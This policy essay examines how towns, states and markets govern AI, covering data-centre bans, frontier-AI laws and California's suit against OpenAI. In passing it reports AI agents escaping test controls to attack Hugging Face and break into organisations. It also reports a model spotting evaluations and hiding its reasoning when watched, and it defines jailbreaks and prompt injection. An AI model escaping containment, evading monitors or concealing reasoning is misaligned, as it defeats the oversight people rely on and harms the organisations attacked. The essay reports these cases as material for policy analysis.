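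Rucci also had a setback when a judge overturned the parcel merger. Two supervisors now want the county to hold its own vote, but the other three prefer to wait for an advisory committee's report in January. A special election would cost about $500,000, while holding the vote at the primary in early 2028 would probably cost nothing extra. One resident urged patience, saying the county needed the income, which she put at $50 million.

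The first moratorium failed for lack of evidence, a problem officials could try to fix. The residents' measure faced a harder problem because it was meant to undo approvals that a developer already held.

### Vested rights and lawsuits

If a local authority changes its rules, a developer with vested rights can still finish a project under the old ones. States differ on when these rights begin. In some, the developer must have a permit and have spent substantial money, while in others a complete application may be enough. WVXU expects Ohio projects that already have permits or are under construction to go ahead largely as planned. But the city of Piqua says it is unclear whether the new ban will affect Meta's site there.

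Thor Equities made a related argument when it sued Urbana in June. It had already submitted its site plan when the city changed its zoning code and imposed a moratorium. If Urbana keeps fighting the suit and loses, it could owe more than $100 million in damages, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026). That is about $9,000 for each of its roughly 11,000 residents. If the city settles, it would receive the $50 million Thor has offered but would have to let the company build. By early November the council had postponed its decision three times, and it was unclear how the ban voters had just approved would affect the case.

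Courts and clerks can also stop a vote or cancel its result. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes a ruling that residents of Independence, Missouri, could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data centre. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected a petition with about 2,800 signatures because it lacked legal descriptions of the land. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) reports that a judge allowed Port Washington, Wisconsin, to vote on whether large tax districts should need public approval, but warned that the result could be invalidated. Voters approved the requirement by two to one.

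Pulaski County mistakenly announced in May that it had passed a moratorium. It had counted ten votes in favour, the number it needed, but then discovered there were only eight. The county later adopted zoning rules instead, which AVAIO is challenging in federal court.

### What can a state overrule?

Local governments get their powers from state constitutions and laws, so a state can usually limit those powers. The new bans are therefore at serious risk of pre-emption, in which state law overrides local law. WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) reports that the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, hopes to persuade Ohio communities to remove their bans and wants a state framework that would separate out "bad actors". A ban in a city charter is better protected from a later council than one in an ordinary ordinance, but the state may still be able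 to override it.

A state can also ban data centres in towns that want them. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it to save a project in the town of Jay. The project later fell through. Her successor, Hannah Pingree, has said she would sign a ban.

In Ohio, a group called Conserve Ohio wants to amend the state constitution to ban data centres above 25 megawatts. It missed the deadline for the 2026 ballot and is aiming for November 2027. The number of signatures required is 10% of the votes cast in the latest election for governor, so a high turnout has raised it from 413,387 to more than 459,000, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). An organiser estimated in mid-November that the group had about 150,000 signatures, roughly a third of what it now needs.

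### How much construction has local opposition stopped?

According to the broadest count, compiled by Heatmap and cited by Xataka, local opposition has led to the cancellation of data centre projects worth more than $260 billion. That is six and a half times what Ohio's chamber of commerce expects companies to invest in the state's data centres through 2030.

A sum in dollars does not show how much computing the projects would have provided. The Harwood site costs about $3 billion for 280 megawatts, or $10.7 million per megawatt:

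$260 billion ÷ $10.7 million per megawatt ≈ 24,000 megawatts

That would equal about 29 sites the size of Abilene. But the real figure could be much lower, because some announced costs include chips, which can cost more than the building. Some developers may also announce projects they cannot finance, and a company that gives up in one county may build in the next. The $260 billion is therefore better evidence of how often projects face opposition than of how much computing the country has lost.

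Some projects may already be moving elsewhere. After the elections, Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition said there were many questions about how attractive Ohio is to the industry, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. However, he has an interest in making bans look costly. Local limits may benefit companies that already have approved sites, because they can charge higher rents when sites are scarce.

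### National replies to local complaints

The federal government and the industry have mostly responded with promises. On March 4, 2026, seven large technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, committing to pay for the power generation and infrastructure their data centres need. The administration extended the pledge to utilities, state officials and data centre developers on July 23, but it remains voluntary, according to MeriTalk. The House of Representatives has also passed a Ratepayer Protection Act, but the Senate would also have to pass it before this Congress ends.

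Shortly after the November votes, an industry group called Infrastructure for America published a "Good Actor Pledge" with seven commitments. Members promise to be open about their projects, cover their own power costs, use as little water as possible and invest in the community. Openness matters because secrecy has caused much of the anger. Construction in Harwood began less than a month after residents learned of the project. But residents cannot enforce either pledge. The bond that Perry requires protects the village much better against a broken promise.

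### Ireland and the Netherlands

National authorities have played a larger role in Europe. Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer paused new data centres in 2019, much as American cities are doing now. In 2022 the Dutch government blocked most new sites that would cover more than 10 hectares and use more than 70 megawatts, with exceptions in two northern areas. A company that meets resistance in one Dutch town therefore can't simply move a project of that size to another.

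Ireland has restricted new data centres through grid connections. Data centres use more than a fifth of the country's metered electricity, and the national grid operator largely stopped offering new connections to them around Dublin after 2021. In December 2025 the energy regulator set new terms requiring a new data centre to provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match its demand. The regulator can enforce this by refusing a connection, which Durham County cannot do.

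## Does authority below the national level make AI safer?

When residents vote on a data centre, they mostly think about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland. The gravest risks of AI extend far beyond the local area. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the people who live beside the data centre that trained it are in no more danger than anyone else. A county that refused a site to reduce this risk would lose all of the tax revenue but receive only a tiny share of the safety benefit, and no benefit if the developer built elsewhere. Local officials therefore have little reason to consider global risks, though limits they adopt for other reasons could still slow dangerous work.

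### What a 25-megawatt cap allows

The most common size limit on the November ballots, 25 megawatts, leaves room for a large training run. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100 chip, including cooling:

25,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW per chip ≈ 17,900 chips

2.9 million chip-days ÷ 17,900 chips ≈ 162 days

Each of the newer GB200 chips needs twice the power, so only about 8,900 would fit, but they would finish the same 10²⁶ FLOP in about 144 days. The run took 100 days without a cap, so the cap adds six to nine weeks. Urbana's limit of 7.5 megawatts would extend the run to about 16 months on the newer chips.

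A cap is a bigger obstacle to the largest training runs. The 100,000 chips that Nvidia's chief executive cited for GPT-6 Astra would draw about 280 megawatts. A capped site with 8,900 chips would take nearly three years to do the work those chips could do in three months. No leading developer would wait that long when it could use an existing site like Abilene or build in another of the country's more than 3,000 counties. It could also link a dozen capped sites, at the extra cost that Rahman estimated for distributed training.

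A cap would also not prevent an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part. Even if each agent had needed its own eight chips, the minimum for running Kimi K3, together they would have used 5,600 chips and about 16 megawatts, well under the limit. The real figure was probably much lower, because one copy of a model can serve many agents at once.

If enough places adopted caps, a shortage of sites could slow the whole industry, though some of the work might move to countries where American inspectors have no authority.

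### Safety conditions in return for a permit

A town could instead use its bargaining power to ask for safer AI. For example, a development agreement could require any company that trains a frontier model on the site to have a recent independent audit, or to admit state inspectors. A clerk could check that an audit report exists, much as clerks check insurance certificates. Judging the quality of the audit would take an expert, and the developer could pay for one.

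The company seeking the permit may own only the building, so the agreement would have to bind its future tenants. The town also needs the legal power to ask for an audit. Under two Supreme Court decisions, *Nollan* (1987) and *Dolan* (1994), a government that demands land in return for a permit must show that the demand is related to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. The court has since applied this test to demands for money. An audit is neither land nor money, but a developer could still object that zoning powers are for regulating land use. A voluntary agreement would be easier to defend than a condition imposed on a permit.

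State law may rule out both. California's frontier AI law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), overrides any local law adopted since January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. California cities approve development agreements by ordinance, so a developer could argue that a safety clause in one is invalid. The Illinois General Assembly's law makes regulating frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State". The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* shows that legislators deleted a sentence that would have stopped cities from regulating what businesses tell consumers about AI, so cities there may have kept some power over ordinary uses of it. New York's law doesn't mention local rules, so its towns have more room to act.

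The local deals described earlier covered money, jobs, water and the size of the site. Congress could strengthen the towns' position. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said in September that he planned a bill to give communities more leverage over data centre developers, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Local bodies have more freedom to set rules for the AI they use themselves. In September 2026 the two largest American school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. A district can do this without knowing how a company trains its models, but it controls only what happens at school and does not change the models themselves.

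### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

A state can regulate every company that does business there, wherever its computers are. It can also make companies report what they do internally and protect employees who reveal wrongdoing. Counties have no comparable power over frontier developers.

California was the first state to use these powers on frontier AI. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who has started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. This last duty covers models that may never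 be released, which the EU's AI Act mostly exempts.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same thresholds and much of the same language. The table draws on the three laws and on a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
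| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Statement of ownership filed with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York has also created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the office can add reporting requirements without a new law. Large developers will pay its costs. The text from the New York State Senate bars these developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing the ownership statement. But the penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which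 is less than 0.1% of the smallest covered company's revenue.

None of the three laws lets a state official block a dangerous model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS found no such requirement in any of the later state bills it examined. Legislators also removed compulsory outside checks from the California and New York bills, though Illinois later adopted such checks. The states' more modest proposals became law, and these resemble what the leading companies already do.

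### Why SB 53 missed the July attack

California's SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, an omission that the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most incidents that companies must report under the law involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as serious harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage. Companies must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

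Shortening the 15-day deadline would not have helped, because OpenAI told the public a day after realising that its agents were the intruders. Requiring companies to report earlier warning signs could have made more difference. OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, so a 72-hour deadline for those reports would have given the state more than five weeks' notice of the worst of the attack. Officials could then have asked questions, though SB 53 would not have let them halt the tests.

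OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but after the Hugging Face attack it called for a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company now wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. This closely describes the Hugging Face attack and is perhaps too narrow, since the next serious incident may be of another kind.

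### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also alleges a violation of public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither law mentions AI, so the state did not have to wait for legislators to fix SB 53.

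The investigation behind the suit produced information that was new to the public. Bonta served a subpoena on September 30. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests, though the public had heard of only 27. No court has tested these allegations. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

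The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be:

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

The penalty could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement to a customer. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, counting misleading communications about its pelvic implants as separate violations. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. A court order on how OpenAI isolates and monitors its tests would improve safety more than a fine would, and could give California more influence over the company's research than SB 53 does.

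Local governments can sometimes sue in this way too. California lets district attorneys and some city attorneys bring unfair competition cases. In 2019, ten of the state's cities and counties won a $305 million settlement from paint manufacturers in a public nuisance suit over lead. But few local governments could afford a long case against OpenAI.

Other states have also used general laws. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over ChatGPT's alleged dangers to the public, citing negligence and deceptive trade practices among other grounds, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By November at least eight states had sued the company over harm to ChatGPT users. Such cases usually begin after the harm has occurred and take years.

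Bonta also had an earlier chance to influence OpenAI, because the state supervises charities and a non-profit foundation controls the company. His office made a deal that allowed OpenAI to complete its for-profit restructuring. According to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups thinks the deal did too little to protect the charity's mission and asked him in May to revisit it.

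### The fight over pre-emption

The Trump administration wants one national policy in place of these state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. That December, Trump signed an executive order against state laws that the administration considers onerous. According to Hendrix (2025), *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, the order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It directed the Commerce Department to list those it judged most onerous and to tie federal broadband money to a state's AI rules. It also directed White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws.

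The order makes an exception for "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms". This exception limits only what the advisers may propose to Congress. It does not stop the task force from suing over a state's data centre rules, and Congress can ignore it. Congress could also leave zoning to towns but restrict their reasons for refusing a site, as it did in 1996 when it barred local authorities from rejecting mobile phone masts because of radio emissions that meet federal limits. A similar law for data centres would let a town refuse a site because of noise but not because of the dangers of AI.

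An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. For that, the administration needs an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The task force argues, among other things, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes that argument harder to win, since it upheld California's standards for pork sold in the state even though most of the pigs live elsewhere. States may find it harder to defend a rule about tests run on a computer in another state than one about a model on sale to their own residents.

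The White House has also pressured state legislators. In February 2026 it said it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah Republican's bill that closely resembled SB 53 and added duties on child safety. Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* points out that Trump's voters strongly supported such protections. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had promised at the signing in December that the administration would not fight state laws on children's safety.

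In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it, and states could still have regulated how people use AI. But by early December, the three main federal bills would all have kept stronger state laws in force. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* had predicted in May that delay in Washington would weaken the case for a lenient national law. Each stricter state law gives safety campaigners more to lose in a federal deal, so they demand more in return. Illinois wrote such a demand into SB 315, which lets developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's only if the federal one requires audits at least as rigorous.

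For now, the three laws are better described as a de facto national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine sees them, than as the emerging "patchwork" described in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A large developer could meet the main requirements by reporting every incident within 72 hours and having one audit a year, both small expenses for a company with revenue above $500 million. Companies' complaint about conflicting rules is reasonable, but it would be stronger if one state required something that another prohibited.

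### Many centres of decision

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gave the best-known defence of divided authority. She and her colleagues studied American police departments in the 1970s and found that small and medium-sized ones often served residents at least as well as large ones. But some specialised services, such as crime laboratories, worked better at a larger scale. She called a system polycentric if it had many independent decision-making centres that could cooperate, compete and learn from one another.

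Applied to AI, her approach would give each task to a level of government that can handle it. A county would decide about land and water, a state could collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers, and a national government would control exports and emergency shutdowns. Overlap is useful because one authority may act when another does not. In 2026 the federal government relied mainly on voluntary commitments from developers, while California investigated OpenAI and took it to court.

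Ostrom later applied the idea to climate change in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), arguing that governments need not wait for a global treaty because local action often brings local benefits such as cleaner air. She also warned that polluters may move to places with weaker rules and that some governments will leave the effort to others. AI is a harder case because a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe even if all the others are careful, whereas halving emissions roughly halves the damage they do.

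Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". State transparency rules meet that condition, but a state that attracted developers by promising not to regulate them would not, since their models could do harm anywhere. The three frontier laws show that states can build on one another's experiments quickly. Within a year, New York had set a shorter reporting deadline than California's and Illinois had added audits. But California's first public report on incidents is due in January 2027 and the Illinois audits start in 2028, so the states have been copying one another's laws before anyone knows how well they work.

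Competition for investment could weaken state rules as it weakens local ones. According to the Los Angeles Times, the AI industry brought California $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Companies also spend on state politics. In February, Meta set up two more political groups, which first spent money in Illinois and Texas, where the company faces opposition to its data centres. California still sued OpenAI, so a state that benefits from the industry can act against it. It may help that SB 53 applies to developers wherever they are headquartered, so a company could not escape it by moving to Texas.

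Good rules can also spread beyond a state. When a company publishes a safety framework for California, people everywhere can read it, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that how the state applies SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world. But a state has little power over a foreign developer with no office or customers there.

On September 4, the legislators behind the three state laws, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent checks. In their letter, quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they wrote that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. They still wanted laws at every level, but asked the companies to begin immediately.

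## Will customers and investors pay for safety?

A developer that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, which is why the state legislators asked for a joint pact. If customers paid more for safer AI, a company could take extra care and still make a profit. The market for safety tools is growing fast, but most of the tools protect the company that buys them, while the worst accidents would mainly hurt other people.

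### What safety companies sell

A business can test an AI agent before using it. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* describes how the start-up sells software that simulates attacks on a customer's system. These attacks include jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals, and prompt injections, which can hide instructions in a web page or email in the hope that an agent will obey them.

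Once the agent is running, the company can route its requests through a gateway that logs them and limits which models and data they reach. Filters can block suspicious instructions sent to the agent or credit card numbers in its output. Monitoring software tracks the agent's actions and raises an alarm if, for instance, it opens files unrelated to its task. Companies also buy software that stops employees from pasting confidential documents into public chatbots, and governance platforms that keep the records a regulator may ask for.

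New Market Pitch's *AI Safety* (2026) lists Goodfire among the companies attracting investors, along with specialists in testing and in controlling agents. Goodfire builds interpretability tools, which are tools for examining a network's internal calculations to find out why it behaves as it does.

### Spending, funding and acquisitions

Gartner (2026), a technology research and advisory firm, expects spending on securing AI to reach $2.8 billion in 2026, 83% more than in 2025, and almost $4.8 billion in 2027.

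| Type of software | 2026 ($ million) | 2027 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of AI applications | 508 | 851 |
| Control of how employees use AI | 433 | 749 |
| Governance platforms | 275 | 462 |
| Gateways | 251 | 429 |
| Other | 1,368 | 2,292 |
| Total | 2,835 | 4,783 |

These figures are rough, and nearly half the money is in the "other" row. In February, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) forecast $492 million of spending on AI governance in 2026, far above the $275 million for governance platforms in the August table, though the two forecasts may not cover the same products.

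Large security companies have entered the market by buying start-ups. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, from autumn 2025, lists eight acquisitions in 18 months. The largest was Palo Alto Networks' $650 million purchase of Protect AI. The eight prices, some of them estimates, total about $2.5 billion. AI developers are buying start-ups too. In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to acquire Promptfoo, which investors had reportedly valued at $86 million the previous summer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) describes the deal as part of a push to help corporate customers reduce risks.

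Paladin Capital Group's *Safety Tech Market Value Exceeded $1 Billion in 2025* counts more than $927 million of venture capital for AI safety, security and assurance in 2025. Paladin invests in this sector, so it has an interest in making the sector look large. New Market Pitch, which sells market research, is the only source of figures for funding rounds in 2026. Its *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) puts the median round at $30 million early in the year, up from $9 million in 2025.

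These sums are small beside the revenue of the AI developers. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's close reading of the company's filing to offer shares to the public. That is about six times what Gartner expects all buyers to spend on securing AI in the whole year. But Gartner counts software that helps organisations use AI, so its figures probably leave out most of what developers spend on their own safety work.

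### Protecting the buyer or the public

A bank that buys a filter to keep its chatbot from revealing account details avoids complaints and lawsuits, and its customers benefit too. But a filter that keeps a model from helping someone make a biological weapon is worth almost nothing to the bank, and can even interfere with legitimate work.

| Tool | Who benefits most |
|---|---|
| Filter against leaks of company data | The buyer and its customers |
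| Test for prompt injection | The buyer, and anyone a hijacked agent might attack |
| Records for regulators | The buyer |
| Filter against help with weapons | The public |
| Protection of model weights from theft | The developer and the public |
| Monitoring of unreleased models | The public and the developer |

Every category Gartner names consists mainly of tools for buyers. Developers must pay for most other categories themselves, and can recover the cost only if customers care about safety or an accident would hurt the company badly enough.

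OpenAI had monitors but did not run them on the test involved in the attack on Hugging Face, so a lack of safety products did not cause the attack. Customers could not have insisted on monitoring, because none of them were using the research model that led the attack.

### Why alignment can pay

An agent that deletes the wrong files or invents figures is a bad product, even to someone unconcerned about catastrophic risk. In 2022 OpenAI compared GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, with a 1.3-billion-weight model that it had trained further on people's ratings of answers. Evaluators preferred the smaller model's answers because it was better at doing what they asked, so alignment had done more for the customer than making the model a hundred times larger.

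Winter and Bullock favour building up governments' ability to regulate, but in their essay *Radical Optionality* they accept that developers also have strong incentives to avoid catastrophic failures, which would damage their reputations and invite new rules.

Anthropic's founders built their strategy on such incentives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, describes a "race to the top", in which one developer shows that a responsible practice is possible and market-like forces push the others to copy it. His main example is hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says the same sometimes happens with customers. The evidence for both claims is his own account. Skilled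 AI researchers are scarce, so they plausibly have more influence on a developer than any single buyer does.

Customers reward only the good behaviour they can see, and sometimes they like bad behaviour. Early tests of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o suggested that users liked it, but the company soon withdrew it because it made the model too flattering and agreeable.

### Does safety work speed up AI?

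The training method that made the small 2022 model so popular also helped turn language models into a mass-market product, and the revenue has funded larger models. Customers will pay most readily for safety work that makes a model more useful, but that work is also the most likely to speed up AI development.

Tools that make AI safer to use have a weaker effect of the same kind. Gartner expects companies to adopt AI faster as they gain confidence in protective software. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, expect a similar benefit from assurance, meaning independent checks that a system works as its supplier claims. Faster adoption gives developers more money for chips and research, though it does not by itself make models more capable.

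Other safety work has little or no such effect. A filter for questions about biological weapons does not add to a model's abilities, and better protection of the weights makes it harder for competitors to catch up by stealing them. Projects like Anthropic's current effort to improve its training data and its models' simulated practice tasks fall in between. Mathur describes this effort as alignment work in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, but better tasks could make a model both more honest and more skilful.

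Amodei admits that his strategy has a related problem. The leading company has the most influence on the others, but staying in the lead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He doubts that the better practices justify the faster race to superintelligence, because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate and because, as Amodei concedes, a company in second place can also set an example.

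### What do business buyers choose?

Many large companies check the AI they buy or build, and buyers care what happens to their data, but in both cases they are looking after themselves. OpenAI says that more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, use Promptfoo's tools, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo to Strengthen AI Agent Security*. Mowshowitz lists problems with data retention in Anthropic's Fable model among the reasons for a weak third quarter.

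There is less sign that customers punish a developer for endangering others. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in three weeks into the third quarter. If many businesses had left over it, Anthropic would have been an obvious alternative. But Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI and others, mainly because customers disliked some of its models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in three months. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic announced on July 30 that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests, so customers who wanted a developer with a clean record had few to choose from.

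Some buyers have rejected safeguards. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic over its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons and turned to OpenAI. Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2 for its investigation partly because the model did not refuse. Hugging Face had a good reason, but both cases show sellers that strict safeguards can lose them business.

### The $20 million safeguard

Suppose that a developer can spend $20 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would cost the company $100 million and everyone else $10 billion. The value of the safeguard is the reduction in risk multiplied by the loss:

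to the company: 1% × $100 million = $1 million

to everyone, including the company: 1% × $10.1 billion = $101 million

A company that considers only its own finances will not spend $20 million on a safeguard that saves it $1 million. The safeguard would also spare other people $100 million in harm, so society as a whole would come out $81 million ahead. The harm to others is an externality. The people at risk can't easily solve the problem by buying the safeguard themselves. If the harm would fall equally on 10 million people, the safeguard is worth $10 to each of them, but each can hope that the others will pay.

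The safeguard is worthwhile to the company only if an accident would cost it at least $2 billion, about a fifth of the total. Liability and insurance can move costs back to the company, and so can damage to its reputation. The example may be too pessimistic for a very large developer. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts Anthropic's market value at around $1.3 trillion. If an accident reduced that by 1%, shareholders would lose $13 billion, and the safeguard would be worth $130 million to them.

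But the harm to outsiders could also be much larger. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he feared a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might, within 6 to 12 months, be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He noted that the July attack had hurt nobody and cost little. That may also explain why customers took it so calmly.

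Part of the damage from an accident would fall on other AI companies. According to Boston 25 News (*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*), Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry. Each developer therefore has a reason to want its competitors to be careful, but would suffer only part of the damage from its own carelessness.

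### A market for lemons

Even customers who would pay for a safer model have trouble recognising one. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in a 1970 paper about used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") but buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, which lowers the average quality of those still for sale.

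The same can happen with AI. Imagine that half the models on sale are careful and half are careless:

| | Careful model | Careless model |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to a buyer, per month | $120 | $80 |
| Cost to the seller, per month | $105 | $70 |

A buyer who cannot tell careful models from careless ones will pay at most $100, their average worth. The careful developer would lose $5 a month on each sale at that price, so it either leaves the market or cuts back on safety. Buyers then expect only careless models and pay no more than $80. Selling the careful model at any price between $105 and $120 would have left both the buyer and the developer better off.

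AI is a harder case than used cars in one respect, because even the seller may not know the quality of its product. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), published by a non-profit that gives career advice, reports that about half the time, OpenAI's model Astra could detect that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when researchers told it that someone was reading. OpenAI released the model even though the testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe, and a customer who ran the same tests could not have told either.

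Used-car dealers overcome buyers' distrust with guarantees and independent inspections, and AI developers can try both. Inspections work best when the inspector has no stake in the sale. Promptfoo's software lets customers test models from any company, but OpenAI, which makes some of those models, has bought Promptfoo. The tests may still be unbiased, but a buyer comparing OpenAI with a competitor has reason to want a second opinion. Knack and colleagues found that supply of and demand for assurance were still limited in British defence, where one might expect buyers to insist on it.

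### What investors were told, and what they did

Anthropic's October 2026 filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including the risk that its technology might threaten humanity's existence. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in the CBS News article *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up. New public companies usually list many risks, according to the same article. Investors bought $81 billion of shares in November, the largest initial offering on record.

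On November 30, the day Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model, its shares rose 15.9%, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. There are several possible explanations besides investors' approval of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that a major index was adding the company at the end of that day, so funds that copy the index had to buy the shares. The October filing had also mentioned a delay of more than a month, so anyone who had read it already knew about that. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports weekend rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in code-breaking. Investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a disaster, but the rise in the share price is poor evidence that they wanted the delay.

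Investors who wanted more caution would have little power to demand it. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and the founders will largely run the company through a special share. Shareholders who object can sell their shares, but they cannot outvote the founders.

### Racing between developers

Competition can make caution expensive even for a company that values it. Suppose two evenly matched companies must each decide whether to test a new model for two more months. The table gives hypothetical profits for the year, after the cost of any accidents.

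| | B waits | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A $1,000 million, B $1,000 million | A $800 million, B $1,150 million |
| A launches | A $1,150 million, B $800 million | A $950 million, B $950 million |

Whatever B does, A earns $150 million more by launching at once, and the same is true for B. So both launch, and each ends up $50 million worse off than if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen without greed, and even when both companies understand that they would be better off if both waited.

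Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection, as 80,000 Hours notes.

### Do developers hold back without a law?

AI companies sometimes put safety ahead of commercial advantage. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up much of a several-month lead. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding how good Astra was at hacking. In September it also stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

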